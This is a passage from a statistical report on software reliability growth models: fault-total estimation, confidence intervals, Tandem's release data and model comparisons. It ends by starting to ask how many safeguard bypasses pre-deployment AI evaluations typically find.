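Many analysts instead report a Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is easy to compute, and it has an upper limit whenever the fitted total is finite. For the record with five discoveries, it runs from 0.6 to 9.8, while the likelihood-ratio interval runs from 1.8 to infinity.

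The symmetric interval assumes that the log-likelihood is shaped like a parabola around its peak. With two parameters, this means that the pairs of a and b that fit equally well form ellipses. Jean drew these contours for several test records. Those for the third record, which had 86 failures in 28.7 hours of running time and a fitted total of 109, were "banana-shaped". A larger total a fits almost as well if the rate per fault b is lower, so the contours follow a curve along which ab is nearly constant. An ellipse can't follow that curve, so it leaves out some of the larger totals that the contours include.

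Jean found that the symmetric and likelihood-ratio intervals for the total differed on this record. Recalculating from the rounded estimates gives roughly 77 to 141 for the symmetric interval and 83 to 163 for the likelihood-ratio interval. The first record in the thesis, from a command and control system, was much further along, with 136 failures out of a fitted total of 142. The two intervals nearly agreed on that record, at 115 to 172 and 115 to 178.

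Jean's remedy was to write the discovery rate as exp(α₁ + α₂t), with α₂ = −b. This makes the contours for the third record much closer to ellipses, and a symmetric interval for α₂ more trustworthy. In the 30-day example, the symmetric interval for b runs from −0.02 to 0.24 per day. It includes zero, which corresponds to an infinite total, so, like the likelihood-ratio interval, it sets no upper limit on the total.

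van Pul measured how often the two kinds of interval contain the true total. The simulations used the Jelinski–Moranda model, with 10,000 replicates for each program size and a test long enough to find 63% of the faults on average. An interval with a nominal level of 95% should contain the true number 95% of the time.

| Faults in the program | Symmetric interval | Likelihood-ratio interval |
|---|---|---|
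| 50 | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| 500 | 91.3% | 94.8% |
| 5,000 | 95.0% | 95.2% |

When there are 50 faults and a test finds about 32 of them, the symmetric interval misses the true total more than four times as often as it should. The estimates have a long tail of high values, and the likelihood-ratio intervals do better because they are wider and extend to higher totals. These figures are for a fixed number of faults, and they don't show that the threshold of 3.84 is accurate for records with only a handful of discoveries.

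A symmetric interval can also include totals smaller than the number of faults already found. In a real record from van Pul's paper, testers of an information system for registering aircraft movements found 43 faults, and the Jelinski–Moranda estimate of the total was 44.07. The paper's variance formula gives a symmetric interval of about 41 to 47, which starts below 43. The likelihood-ratio interval is 43 to 50.

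### The expected total and the faults in one program

The lower limit of 1.8 for the 30-day record is possible even though the team has already found five faults, because a is an average over many programs of the same kind. A program with five faults could well come from a population that averages only two or three.

For Jean's command and control system, the 95% interval for a was 115 to 178, although testers had already seen 136 failures. A manager deciding whether to ship needs the interval for the expected number of failures still to come, which was only 3 to 12.

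The difference between a and a single program's count also explains the earlier result in *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* that estimates of a don't converge even in an endless test. As T grows, e^(−bT) approaches zero and the fitted total approaches n, a single Poisson draw that typically differs from its mean a by about √a. If an endless test of the 30-day system found no sixth fault, the 95% interval for a would still run from 1.8 to 10.7, even though no faults remained. The estimate of b doesn't converge either, because a program with n faults provides only n discovery times for estimating it.

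*On inconsistency of estimators of parameters of non-homogeneous Poisson process models* (Nayak, Bose and Kundu, 2008) proves that this holds for every Poisson-process model with a finite expected total. Switching to another of these models, such as the delayed S-shaped model, therefore doesn't help.

The same three statisticians argue for the model with a fixed number of faults in Kundu, Nayak and Bose (2008), *Are Nonhomogeneous Poisson Process Models Preferable to General-Order Statistics Models*. They found that it always fits the record with a higher likelihood, because the Poisson model's likelihood is an average over possible values of N, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. In their simulations, the Poisson model's estimates were unreliable when the expected total was small and testing was short, and the two models behaved alike after longer testing.

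For the 30-day record, the fixed-number model gives a much narrower interval for N, from 5 to 7 with the threshold of 3.84. Under this model, the record is 32 times as probable with five faults as with infinitely many. For the best Goel–Okumoto fit, the corresponding ratio is 6.5.

Most of that ratio comes from the twelve days after the fifth find, when the team found nothing. *Nuisance structure and the detection boundary for population size* (2026) gives the exact likelihood of a finite N relative to an infinite one for a test that stops at a set number of discoveries. If the team had stopped at the fifth find, on day 18, the formula would give a ratio of only 2.5. The twelve days without a find account for the remaining factor of 13.

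The interval of 5 to 7 is too narrow, however, because the threshold is wrong for such a small record. If five faults arrive at a constant rate, an upper limit should appear in about 2.5% of tests. Exact calculation shows that one appears in 2.9% of tests with the Goel–Okumoto interval and 13% with the Jelinski–Moranda interval. A constant rate would also produce five discoveries with an average day of 7.8 or earlier about 3.1% of the time, which is too often to reject a constant rate at the 2.5% level. The fixed-number model removes the uncertainty about the population, but it adds no evidence that discoveries are running out. Spreij avoided the approximate threshold by deriving the distribution of the statistic that determines the Jelinski–Moranda estimate. Analysts can use that distribution to construct intervals for N directly.

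### What larger systems change

Larger systems allow better estimates. Van Pul's theory keeps test length fixed and lets the number of faults grow, so the number of discoveries grows while the fraction found stays the same. Van Pul thought this more relevant to practice, where a program has many faults and testers have found an intermediate fraction of them. Jean called the approach artificial "in a sense" but used it to justify approximate standard errors, because it restores the usual large-sample results.

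Under this approach the error in the estimate grows only as the square root of the number of faults, so it shrinks as a share of the total. For the Jelinski–Moranda model, van Pul's result is

variance of the estimate ≈ N·(1 − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x) − x² − 2), with x = bT.

The corresponding variance under Goel–Okumoto is larger by exactly a. This extra term is the Poisson uncertainty that remains however long testing continues, while the term above goes to zero as x grows.

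For a program with 100 faults, the formula gives a standard error of about 6 when testers have found 90% of them, 15 at 75%, 51 at 50% and 209 at 25%. The last two are too large for a normal approximation to be useful, but they show how steeply precision falls when testing stops early. For the standard error to be as low as 10% of the total, a program would have to contain about 32 faults if testers had found 90% of them, about 2,600 if they had found half, and almost 44,000 if they had found a quarter.

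## How far have estimates swung on real projects?

Companies seldom publish their test records, so outsiders can rarely check how a model's estimate of total defects changes during a test. Wood's 1996 report on Tandem is an exception. For four software releases, it lists weekly test hours and defect counts and, for the later weeks of each test, the model's estimate at the time. It also gives the number of defects found in the first year after release.

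### The Tandem record

The tests lasted between 12 and 20 weeks and took between about 5,000 and 11,300 hours of execution time. To keep the real figures confidential, Wood set Release 1 to 10,000 hours and 100 defects and rescaled the other releases by the same two factors. Rescaling the counts changes the fitted total in proportion, and rescaling the hours doesn't change it, so the published totals swing by the same percentages as the real ones. But readers can't tell how much of each swing would arise by chance alone, because they don't know how many defects Tandem really found.

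Each week, Wood refitted the Goel–Okumoto curve by least squares to the cumulative counts so far. The last column below is the number of defects found in testing plus those found in the first year after release.

| Release | First printed total | Lowest | Highest | Last | Found by the end of the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 (week 10) | 98 | 139 | 133 | 134 |
| 2 | 203 (week 10) | 178 | 203 | 184 | 128 |
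| 3 | 163 (week 8) | 84 | 163 | 84 | 81 |
| 4 | 84 (week 10) | 44 | 84 | 52 | 51 |

In week 10, Release 1 had 75 known defects and a fitted total of 98, which left 23 to find. Testers found 25 more before the test ended, and another 34 turned up in the first year. The week 10 estimate of remaining defects was therefore less than half of the 59 found later.

The estimate for Release 4 moved the other way. In week 10 it implied that 55 defects remained. Two weeks later it implied 12, although testers had found only three more. They had added nearly 2,800 hours of testing to the first 6,000, and because they found so few new defects in that time, the estimated total fell to 44. It then rose slowly to 52.

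### Release 3, week by week

Release 3 had the shortest test and the least stable estimates. In week 7, Wood measured effort first in test hours and then as a percentage of the planned hours. The first fit gave a total of 5,000 defects and the second gave 400. Changing the unit of time can't change the best-fitting total, so at least one fit had missed it. Wood said neither was close to the right value of about 100, and recommended rescaling the hours to help the software find a solution.

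Judging from the printed counts, the trouble seems to have been in the data as well as the software. For week 7, the sum of squared gaps is smallest, at 18.8, when the total is about 760. It is only slightly larger for a total of 400 (19.0), a total of 5,000 (18.9), or a straight line (19.0), which corresponds to an infinite total. An optimiser that stops when improvements become tiny could stop almost anywhere in that range.

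Maximum likelihood gives no finite total for that week, because the average defect was found 50.7% of the way through the hours tested so far. The table shows a refit of the printed counts for weeks 3 to 12, using the weekly-count version of the likelihood equation in Wood's report. For weeks 8 to 12, the results are within two defects of the maximum likelihood figures he printed.

| Week | Test hours | Defects found | Maximum likelihood total | Wood's least-squares total |
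|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 715 | 13 | 20 | – |
| 4 | 1,137 | 20 | 46 | – |
| 5 | 1,799 | 28 | 52 | – |
| 6 | 2,438 | 40 | 278 | – |
| 7 | 2,818 | 48 | infinite | 400 or 5,000 |
| 8 | 3,574 | 54 | 126 | 163 |
| 9 | 4,234 | 57 | 86 | 107 |
| 10 | 4,680 | 59 | 80 | 93 |
| 11 | 4,955 | 60 | 77 | 87 |
| 12 | 5,053 | 61 | 79 | 84 |

The early estimates of the total were finite but far too small. The week 4 estimate was 46 defects, but testers had found 48 by week 7. The week 5 estimate was 52, and the count passed it in week 8. A team that stopped testing after five weeks would have had a plausible estimate of 24 remaining defects, but 53 more appeared by the end of the first year.

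A burst of discoveries caused the jump in weeks 6 and 7. Testers found about 13 defects per 1,000 hours in weeks 2 to 5, about 20 in weeks 6 and 7, and about 6 for the rest of the test. If the printed counts were the real ones, chance could plausibly explain the burst, since testers found 20 defects in those two weeks and the earlier rate would have given about 14. If Tandem's real counts were several times higher, something in the testing or the code had probably changed. Either way, nobody could have known from the record in week 7 that the rate was about to fall by two-thirds.

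### The case for the method

By the end of testing the model did much better.

| Release | Predicted remaining defects | Defects found in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |

For three of the four releases, the prediction was within three defects of the outcome, although Tandem's testing mostly violated the model's assumptions. Wood called the predictions surprisingly close. In all three cases, the fitted model estimated that testing had found between 73% and 81% of the defects, and the discovery rate had clearly fallen.

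The agreement is less impressive given how many ways Wood could have made the predictions. He tried nine growth curves, three measures of effort, three fitting methods, and counts of either confirmed defects or raw problem reports. He preferred his version of least squares partly because it matched the field data slightly better, so the field data helped choose the method. With maximum likelihood, the same four records give 22 remaining defects against 34 found, 68 against 8, 17 against 20, and, for Release 4, 20 against 9.

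Changing the measure of effort shifted the estimates even more. When Wood measured Release 3 by the number of test cases run, the final fit implied 71 remaining defects instead of 23, because Tandem ran many short automated tests early. When he measured Release 4 in calendar weeks, the fit didn't converge until week 15. It then gave estimated totals of 457, 178, 125, 101 and 85 in successive weeks, while the estimates based on execution time stayed between 48 and 52.

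Execution time is a good measure to prefer because it doesn't accumulate while a schedule conflict or a major defect holds up testing. But Wood still had to use judgment in measuring it. For Release 4, he added other groups' test hours to those of the main testers because the other groups were reporting many of the defects. He acknowledged that he had to adjust the data or the technique for different releases, and that no single methodology had produced all the predictions.

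The estimate also depended on the choice of growth curve. At the end of Release 1's test, the delayed S-shaped curve gave a total of 102 defects, and the Pareto curve, in which some defects are easier to find than others, gave 462. The Goel–Okumoto total of 133 was almost exactly right, but the testers had no way to know that when they finished.

The first-year counts are also inexact because they include problem reports that Tandem's developers had not finished analysing. Some of those would turn out to be duplicates or not defects at all. Wood says that on some releases, defects found after the first year roughly offset these invalid reports.

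### A stable estimate that was wrong

Release 2 had the steadiest estimates of the four. After week 11 the estimated total stayed between 178 and 184, and the final estimate implied 64 remaining defects. Only eight appeared in the first year.

Wood explained that Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used. Release 3 was much the same software with some added features and performance improvements, and its testing began in week 17 of Release 2's testing. He therefore treated the two as a single release, with code added partway through testing.

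His two-stage method, which he took from a 1987 textbook by John Musa and colleagues, works as follows.

1. Fit one Goel–Okumoto curve to the discoveries before the new code arrived, and another to those after it.
2. Use the two curves to estimate when testers would have found each defect if all the code had been there from the start.
3. Move the discoveries to those times, which shifts them earlier, and fit a single curve to the adjusted record.

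The new code arrived at about 9,700 hours, where the combined discovery curve turns upward again. The adjusted fit gave a total of 214 defects. Testers had found 181 in the two releases, so by that estimate 33 remained, compared with 28 found in the first year.

The repair has a sensible rationale, but Wood gives two accounts of its origin in the report. In one, he made such changes while building the models, because the differences between the releases were evident during testing. In the other, he examined Release 2 in detail because its estimate had been much too high. If the second account is right, the accurate combined prediction is weaker evidence, since Wood already knew that the simple model had failed.

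The estimate of 184 may also have been closer to the number of defects in the code than the eight field defects suggest. Few customers used Release 2, so few of its defects had a chance to appear. The first-year count also excluded any defects that Tandem's own staff found while testing Release 3. That test found 61 defects, and Tandem assigned each one to the release in which it was found, even if an earlier release already contained it. Some of the 61 may have been among the 64 that the estimate predicted were left in Release 2. A manager who relied on the estimate to plan support for Release 2 would still have expected eight times as many defects as appeared in the field, and the estimate's stability would not have revealed the error.

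### When does the estimate settle?

Wood reports that the fitted values don't become stable until about 60% of the way through a test. He bases this on Tandem's experience, Musa's textbook, and a case study by three engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories. The Tandem releases needed about 70%, measured in execution time. He suggests counting the estimated total as stable when it changes by no more than 10% from one week to the next.

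The published totals allow a check of that suggestion. The table gives the first week from which every weekly change was within 10%.

| Release | Week | Share of test hours | Total in that week | Found by the end of the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 65% | 107 | 134 |
| 2 | 11 | 70% | 192 | 128 |
| 3 | 11 | 98% | 87 | 81 |
| 4 | 13 | 85% | 45 | 51 |

The two releases whose estimates settled earliest had the least accurate totals at that point. Release 1 met the 10% criterion every week, but its estimate rose from 98 to 139 between weeks 10 and 17 in small steps, nearly all of them upward. A limit on weekly changes can't detect a steady drift or the kind of constant error seen in Release 2.

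A more basic problem with the 60% rule is that the team must know how long the test will be. The percentages in Wood's tables are based on the final number of test hours, which nobody knew for certain during testing. A team can use its planned hours instead, but if the estimate is meant to help decide when to stop, the plan depends on the estimate. Suppose Tandem had planned to end Release 3's test at 3,574 hours, the point it reached in week 8. By week 6 the test would have been 68% complete, yet the maximum likelihood estimate of total faults went from 278 that week to infinity the next.

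The rule probably works as well as it does because teams usually keep testing until discoveries slow down, and the slowdown has often begun by 60% of the way through. In a test that ends on a fixed date, discoveries may never slow down. Wood says the data must begin to bend before the estimate can settle, and this seems to be the real requirement. He thought waiting until 60% was acceptable because management wouldn't watch the model closely until near the end of testing.

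A check based on the data collected so far does not require knowing how long the test will last. Gentzler and Andrews (1990), in *Data stability in an application of a software reliability model*, fitted the Goel–Okumoto model to a large software project at AG Communication Systems in Phoenix. The estimates were inaccurate in the early phases of system testing, when reliability had not yet grown enough. They then devised a simple way to measure how stable the data were in this respect, so that testers could tell when to expect reasonable estimates.

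The Laplace trend statistic can serve as a similar check, but not a reliable one. For Release 3, with each defect placed at the middle of its week, the statistic is 0.2 in week 7, −1.2 in week 8 and −2.3 in week 9. After the burst of discoveries, the slowdown first reaches the one-sided 5% level (−1.64) in week 9, when the maximum likelihood total is 86, close to the 81 defects that had appeared by the end of the first year. But the statistic had reached −1.8 in week 2, when testers had found only nine defects and the maximum likelihood total was 9.4. A team that relied on the check that week would have thought its search almost finished. The check would also have failed for Release 2, where the statistic was about −3 at the end of the test and the forecast of field defects was eight times too high. The statistic's values depend on the rescaled counts, and would be further from zero if Tandem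 had found more defects than it printed.

Ehrlich, Lee and Molisani (1990), Bell Laboratories engineers whom Wood cites, proposed in *Applying reliability measurement* that a system be released once its measured failure rate was acceptable to customers, without estimating the total number of faults. They tried this on test data from a large telecommunications testing system that AT&T had already released. The data gave the number of errors per command executed while testers ran the system under a controlled load that imitated its busiest hour. They concluded that the approach was feasible during a live test if the test used this kind of load. A current failure rate is easier to estimate than a total because it doesn't depend on what would happen in unlimited further testing. But it applies to customers only if the test resembles their use, and Wood doubted that Tandem's tests did.

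### Wood's 90% intervals

Wood considered a model reasonably accurate if the actual number of defects fell within its 90% confidence interval. He also warned that this interval was often more than twice as wide as the predicted number of remaining defects. At the end of Release 4's test, for example, the maximum likelihood estimate was 62 total defects, with 20 remaining. The interval ran from 51 to 106, a width of 55. The actual total was 51, at the bottom of the interval.

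He found none of his intervals very satisfactory but thought the maximum likelihood ones were the most credible. His least-squares intervals for Release 4 were so narrow that those from weeks 12 to 14 excluded the method's final estimate of 52. An older version of least squares, which uses the logarithms of the weekly discovery rates, gave a total of 325 in week 18, with an interval from −3,196 to 3,846.

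Even the maximum likelihood interval may be too narrow for the counts in the report. Applying Wood's formulas to the printed count of 42 defects gives an estimated total of 66 and an interval from 49 to about 390. Wood most likely calculated the published interval from Tandem's real counts, which would then have been higher, and rescaled it. His appendix shows that maximum likelihood intervals don't scale in proportion to the counts, so a team that really had found 42 defects should expect an interval closer to the wider one.

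### Comparisons over many projects

Four releases from one company are a small sample. In *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013) fitted eight growth curves to 50 sets of failure data (22 from system testing, 10 from use in the field and 18 from open-source projects), including the four Tandem releases. They fitted each curve to the first two-thirds of the data points and used it to predict the cumulative number of failures at the end of the record.

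A curve succeeded if it fitted the first part well (an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit) and its prediction was within 10% of the actual count. The table shows the five curves with the most successes.

| Curve | System test (22) | Field (10) | Open source (18) | All (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection S-shaped | 10 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 12 | 5 | 1 | 18 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
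| Logistic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gompertz | 3 | 2 | 8 | 13 |

The Goel–Okumoto model could be fitted to 47 of the 50 data sets but met both criteria on only 15. Even the best curve succeeded less than half the time. The task was easier than estimating the total number of faults, since it only required forecasting the last third of a record whose end the researchers already knew.

Musa–Okumoto, a curve with no upper limit, was the most successful on the 32 industrial data sets. It met both criteria on 17 of them, against nine for Goel–Okumoto. A curve with no finite total can therefore forecast the next stretch of testing at least as well as one that has a total, so a good forecast is weak evidence for the total. This doesn't prove that those programs had an unlimited number of faults. On system-test data, several of the other curves also tended to underestimate the number of faults, which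 is the more dangerous mistake for a team deciding whether to release.

Larger studies that report excellent fits don't show how far estimates swing during a project. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* fitted nine curves to 88 open-source projects with 383,788 defects between them. Goel–Okumoto had an average R² of 0.935, which ranked seventh of the nine. Duane's curve, a power of time with no upper limit, averaged 0.963. Cumulative counts can only rise, and many smooth rising curves will follow them closely. The paper fitted the curves to whole project histories, so its results are little guide to what a team would have estimated partway through.

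Stringfellow and Andrews (2002) developed a procedure for choosing a model during system testing. They refitted several growth curves to weekly failure counts, selected among them as the data came in, and used the selected curves to estimate how many failures would remain after release. Andersson (2007), in *A replicated empirical study of a selection method*, tried the procedure in a different development environment. It predicted the number of failures with a low relative error, but only with changed values for the stability and fit criteria. A team using it for the first time wouldn't know which values to set.

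*Selecting software reliability growth models and improving their predictive accuracy* compared eight models on 11 large projects and found that the logistic and Gompertz curves best predicted the final number of faults. Adding growth rates from previous projects made the predictions more accurate. The study also found that trend analysis could identify the right shape of curve at 50% of project time. Like the 60% rule, this assumes that the team knows when the project will end.

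*Good enough reliability models*, a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, argues that there is too little data to be confident that any proposed model consistently predicts better than the others. According to the post, researchers usually fit slightly modified versions of existing models to a few tiny data sets, and nearly all of the data come from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s.

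## Do other ways of estimating remove the problem?

An analyst who has only a few discoveries and can't wait for more can still change the estimation method. Most alternatives to a maximum likelihood fit of the Goel–Okumoto curve give a finite total more often. That is an improvement only if the alternative adds information that the discovery dates lack.

### Least squares

Wood's least-squares fits for Tandem's Release 3 gave a total of 400 or 5,000, depending on the unit of time and the solver, in a week when maximum likelihood gave no total. Least squares can also give a precise total that looks believable. Suppose a 30-day test finds faults on days 1, 3, 6, 11, 18, 25, 27 and 29. The maximum likelihood total is infinite, but a least-squares fit to the running count at each discovery gives 8.8, as if only one fault were left. If the team logs the same finds in six-day blocks, the least-squares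 total is about 10 and the maximum likelihood total is about 30.

The low totals come from treating each running count as a separate measurement. Each count includes all earlier finds, so the lucky early finds on days 1, 3 and 6 raise every later count and influence the fit repeatedly. The fitted curve then predicts about 0.65 faults in the last six days, when testers found three.

### A fixed number of faults

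The Jelinski–Moranda model treats the total as a fixed whole number instead of an average. Jean fitted it to the same simulated records as the Goel–Okumoto model. The table shows how often each model gave no finite total when testers had found half the faults on average.

| Average number of faults | Goel–Okumoto | Jelinski–Moranda |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 28.9% | 11.4% |
| 25 | 26.2% | 11.8% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 9.6% |
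| 100 | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| 200 | 2.2% | 1.7% |

Whenever the Jelinski–Moranda total was infinite, the Goel–Okumoto total was too. The Goel–Okumoto total was also infinite in some cases where the Jelinski–Moranda total was finite, because Jelinski–Moranda can still give a finite total when the average discovery time is slightly later.

The difference comes from how the models treat the number of finds. Under Goel–Okumoto the count is Poisson, and the analyst can match its mean to n for any value of b, so the count provides no information about b. Under Jelinski–Moranda the count is binomial. For a given mean, a binomial count varies less when the total is small, so a small total makes the observed count more probable. In the eight-discovery record, a total of 14 makes the count of eight 1.5 times as probable as a constant rate does, but makes the eight dates about a fifth less probable. The estimate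 of 14 therefore comes entirely from the count.

Jelinski–Moranda also gives a finite total more often than Goel–Okumoto when discoveries are not slowing down. With seven or eight discoveries at a constant rate, it does so about 74% of the time, against 50% for Goel–Okumoto. In Jean's hardest case it does so 89% of the time, only 1.2 times as often as at a constant rate. The same ratio for Goel–Okumoto is 1.4, so a finite total from Jelinski–Moranda is even weaker evidence that the faults are running out.

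### Changing the curve

In 1993, Hossain and Dahiya proposed a modified Goel–Okumoto model that is more likely to give a finite estimate. The discovery record is unchanged, so the improvement comes from the new model. The same is true when the delayed S-shaped curve gives a finite total for the eight-discovery record.

More flexible curves have the same weakness. *Software Reliability Models with Bathtub-shaped Fault Detection*, by Nafreen and Fiondella, studies models in which the detection rate per fault can fall, level off and then rise as testers learn the code. Some of them include Goel–Okumoto as a special case. One of these models, fitted to a record of 328 faults found over 19 weeks, estimated a total of 349. The same fitted curve puts the number of faults found at the start of testing at about −9, when it should be zero.

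They compared models on how well each fitted the record, with a penalty for extra parameters, and on how well each predicted the last two weeks when fitted to the first 17. The two criteria favoured different models, and neither tests a model's estimate of the total number of faults.

### Better fitting algorithms

Some failures to get an estimate are purely numerical. The standard Newton–Raphson method can fail if its starting values are far from the answer. Nagaraju and Fiondella developed a more dependable procedure in *An Implicit Expectation Conditional Maximization Algorithm for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability*. It updates one parameter at a time while holding the others fixed. Every step raises the likelihood, so the procedure moves steadily to the maximum.

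They compared the running times of two versions of it on ten published records but didn't test whether the totals were accurate. There was no reason to expect a change, since both versions look for the same peak. For the Goel–Okumoto model, the simpler version amounts to solving the single equation for b given earlier.

If the likelihood has no peak, a reliable optimization algorithm will keep raising the estimated total until its stopping rule ends the search. In the eight-discovery record, the log-likelihood is within 0.0001 of its ceiling at a total of about 470 and within 10⁻¹⁰ at about 460,000, so the reported total depends on the program's stopping tolerance. Analysts can avoid this by checking, before fitting the model, whether the average discovery time is before the midpoint.

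### Prior beliefs about the total

Before testing, a Bayesian analyst assigns a probability to each possible total. The analyst then updates these probabilities, called the prior, with the test record. If the prior is a proper probability distribution, the updated median is always finite. But when testing finds few faults, that median may depend more on the prior than on the record.

The five-discovery record (days 1, 3, 6, 11 and 18 of 30) shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose the program has a fixed number of faults N, and the analyst considers all orders of magnitude of b equally likely. Averaging the likelihood over b multiplies the prior probability of each N by

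N(N − 1)(N − 2)(N − 3)(N − 4) / (N − 3.7)⁵.

The 3.7 is the number of finds minus the sum of the discovery times divided by the length of the test, or 5 − 39/30. The multiplier is 32 for a total (N) of 5, 3.0 for 10, 1.6 for 20 and 1.1 for 100, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The data therefore favour very small totals but provide little basis for distinguishing between larger ones, so how much probability the larger totals keep depends on the prior.

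Two common ways to express ignorance about the total number of faults, N, are to make every total equally likely or to make the probability proportional to 1/N. The second gives about the same weight to totals from 10 to 20 as to totals from 20 to 40. Both need an upper limit on N. The comparison of weights is this report's own calculation.

| Prior on the total | Median | 95% upper limit | Chance that no faults remain |
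|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, up to 100 | 25 | 92 | 18% |
| Equal, up to 1,000 | about 460 | about 950 | 3% |
| 1/N, up to 100 | 6 | 54 | 46% |
| 1/N, up to 1,000 | 6 | about 450 | 40% |

The same five dates can therefore give a median of 6 or 460. Under the equal prior, the median depends mostly on the upper limit the analyst chooses.

Littlewood and Sofer used priors in an early correction to the Jelinski–Moranda model, in which the discovery rate falls in a straight line as the number of repairs grows. Early data lie at the left end of the line, so they determine the starting rate, Nb, fairly well. The total is the number of repairs at which the line reaches zero, and a small error in the slope changes that number a lot. Littlewood and Sofer therefore put priors on the starting rate and the rate per fault instead of on the total.

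They tested the repair on failure records that John Musa had collected, and it predicted reliability better than maximum likelihood on all the records they analysed. In one record, the fitted total had kept equalling the number of faults already found. For that program, the repaired model gave a probability well below 1 that no faults remained. But its predictions were still mostly too optimistic.

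In practice they used flat priors for both rates, which favour small totals because the total is the starting rate divided by the rate per fault. If someone draws two numbers uniformly from the same range, the first is more than ten times the second only 5% of the time. For the five-discovery record, these priors imply a chance of about 73% that no faults remain.

A prior can help if it includes real knowledge, such as fault counts from earlier releases of the same product by the same team. It is the only remedy so far that can add information about the total number of faults.

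### Faults that differ in how easily testers find them

Littlewood and Sofer blamed the remaining optimism on the assumption that all faults are equally easy to find. If testers find the easy ones first, early repairs lower the failure rate more than later ones. The plot is then a curve that flattens out, and a straight line fitted to its steep early part reaches zero too soon. They also noticed that the estimated starting rate fell as data accumulated in every Musa record they had analysed, as one would expect from a curve.

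If fault i has its own rate bᵢ, the expected number found by time t is the sum of 1 − e^(−bᵢt) over all the faults. Early data contain almost no information about faults with very small rates. For example, the Goel–Okumoto fit to the five-discovery record gives a total of 5.2. Adding 100 faults that each take 10,000 days to find on average raises the total to 105, but it raises the expected number found in 30 days by only 0.3, and the record is still 96% as probable as before. Adding 1,000 faults that each take 100,000 days on average instead has almost exactly the same effect on the record's probability. Test data can therefore support a lower bound on the total, but not an upper bound without a further assumption.

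Other curves have no finite total. The table compares several fits to the same five dates and gives the number of faults each predicts testers will find in the next 30 days.

| Curve | Total | Expected in the next 30 days | Probability of the record, relative to Goel–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | 5.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Goel–Okumoto plus 100 hard faults | 105 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Musa–Okumoto (logarithmic) | none | 1.3 | 0.75 |
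| Power of time | none | 2.4 | 0.41 |
| Constant rate | none | 5.0 | 0.15 |

A Musa–Okumoto process would produce this record three-quarters as often as the best-fitting Goel–Okumoto process, so the data are only weak evidence for a finite total over an unlimited one. The forecasts for the next 30 days also differ, and the team can check those by testing for another 30 days, but no feasible amount of testing would show whether the 100 hard faults exist.

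The problem does not disappear with more data. Nagaraju and Fiondella also fitted a Weibull curve, a(1 − e^(−bt^c)), to a record of 136 failures that appears to be the command and control record in Jean's thesis. This is the Goel–Okumoto curve when c = 1, but their best fit had c = 0.68. A mixture of easy and hard faults can produce a value below 1. The record is about 5,000 times as probable under the Weibull fit as under the best Goel–Okumoto fit.

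The Weibull model estimates 172.5 failures in total, which leaves about 36 still to come, far above the Goel–Okumoto interval of 3 to 12. That interval was narrow only because the Goel–Okumoto model assumes that all faults are equally easy to find.

### Miller and Sofer's argument against a single curve

Ariela Sofer and Douglas Miller made the general case in a paper in Miller (1991), *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*. Suppose that testers choose inputs at random in a way that doesn't change over time, and that developers repair each fault immediately and perfectly. Each fault then has a constant rate until testers find it, and the overall rate is a sum of declining exponentials. Any such sum falls ever more slowly, and its successive derivatives alternate in sign. Mathematicians call such a function completely monotone.

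Miller had also shown the converse, that virtually any completely monotone rate can arise from some collection of faults. The Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto curves are both completely monotone, as are many others. The assumptions about testing therefore give no reason to pick one of them, and Sofer and Miller concluded that prediction from a single parametric family "cannot be justified".

They proposed dropping the formula and keeping only the pattern of signs. Their method finds the smooth curve with that pattern that is closest to the record, then works out the highest and lowest ways to continue it. With only the first two conditions (the count never falls, and the rate never rises), the lowest continuation has no further discoveries, while the highest keeps the latest rate forever. Adding the third condition raises the lower limit but leaves the upper one unchanged. With the fourth, which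 they used in their tests, the upper continuation may bend at first but ends as a straight line, so it usually still has no finite total.

They tested the idea on 16 simulated processes, each with 40 failures expected in the observation period, and predicted the number of failures in a further period a quarter as long. When the data followed a logarithmic curve, the Goel–Okumoto model predicted between 5% and 89% too few failures on average. When the data followed a Goel–Okumoto curve, the logarithmic model predicted between 12% too many and about 20 times the true number. In most cases, the model that had generated the data predicted best and their own method second best.

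However, the method doesn't give a usable confidence interval. The range between the two continuations included the true expected number in only about 6% to 40% of simulations, because the method treats the smoothed past as exact. The midpoint was also a poor forecast when few failures were left. In the most extreme case, the method predicted 0.88 failures when the expected number was 0.12.

### The case for simple models late in testing

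An unjustified model may still predict well. Keiller and Miller fitted six curves to the first 10% to 90% of the test time in 20 software failure records, then predicted the number of failures in the rest of each record.

The logarithmic curve did best, with an average error of 91% of the actual number after a tenth of the test and 40% after nine-tenths. Goel–Okumoto's errors at the same points were 103% and 47%. Few failures remained late in the test, so even small misses produced large percentage errors. With a tenth of the test to go, the logarithmic prediction was within 1.1 failures of the actual number on 15 of the 20 records. Tandem's final predictions were also close for three of four releases, which is further evidence that simple models can work late in testing.

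Keiller and Miller also tried eight procedures that chose among the six curves based on how well each had fitted or predicted the data so far. None did better overall than the logarithmic or Goel–Okumoto curve alone. They could not say whether their selection rules were poor or whether past performance is a bad guide to which curve will predict best.

They concluded that the predictions had some value for planning the maintenance of moderately reliable software. This reasonably supports short forecasts made late in a test, but it helps little with estimating the total number of faults, because the most accurate curve in their study has no total. They also warned that these models cannot distinguish a program with no faults left from a program with one, and that nobody should rely on them for safety-critical software.

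## How many discoveries does a pre-deployment AI evaluation produce?

In Wood's rescaled records, each Tandem test found between 42 and 120 defects. Testers of AI systems usually make far fewer discoveries. Published counts of serious ways around one system's safeguards found before release mostly run from zero to thirteen, and the publishers rarely report when in the test each discovery came.

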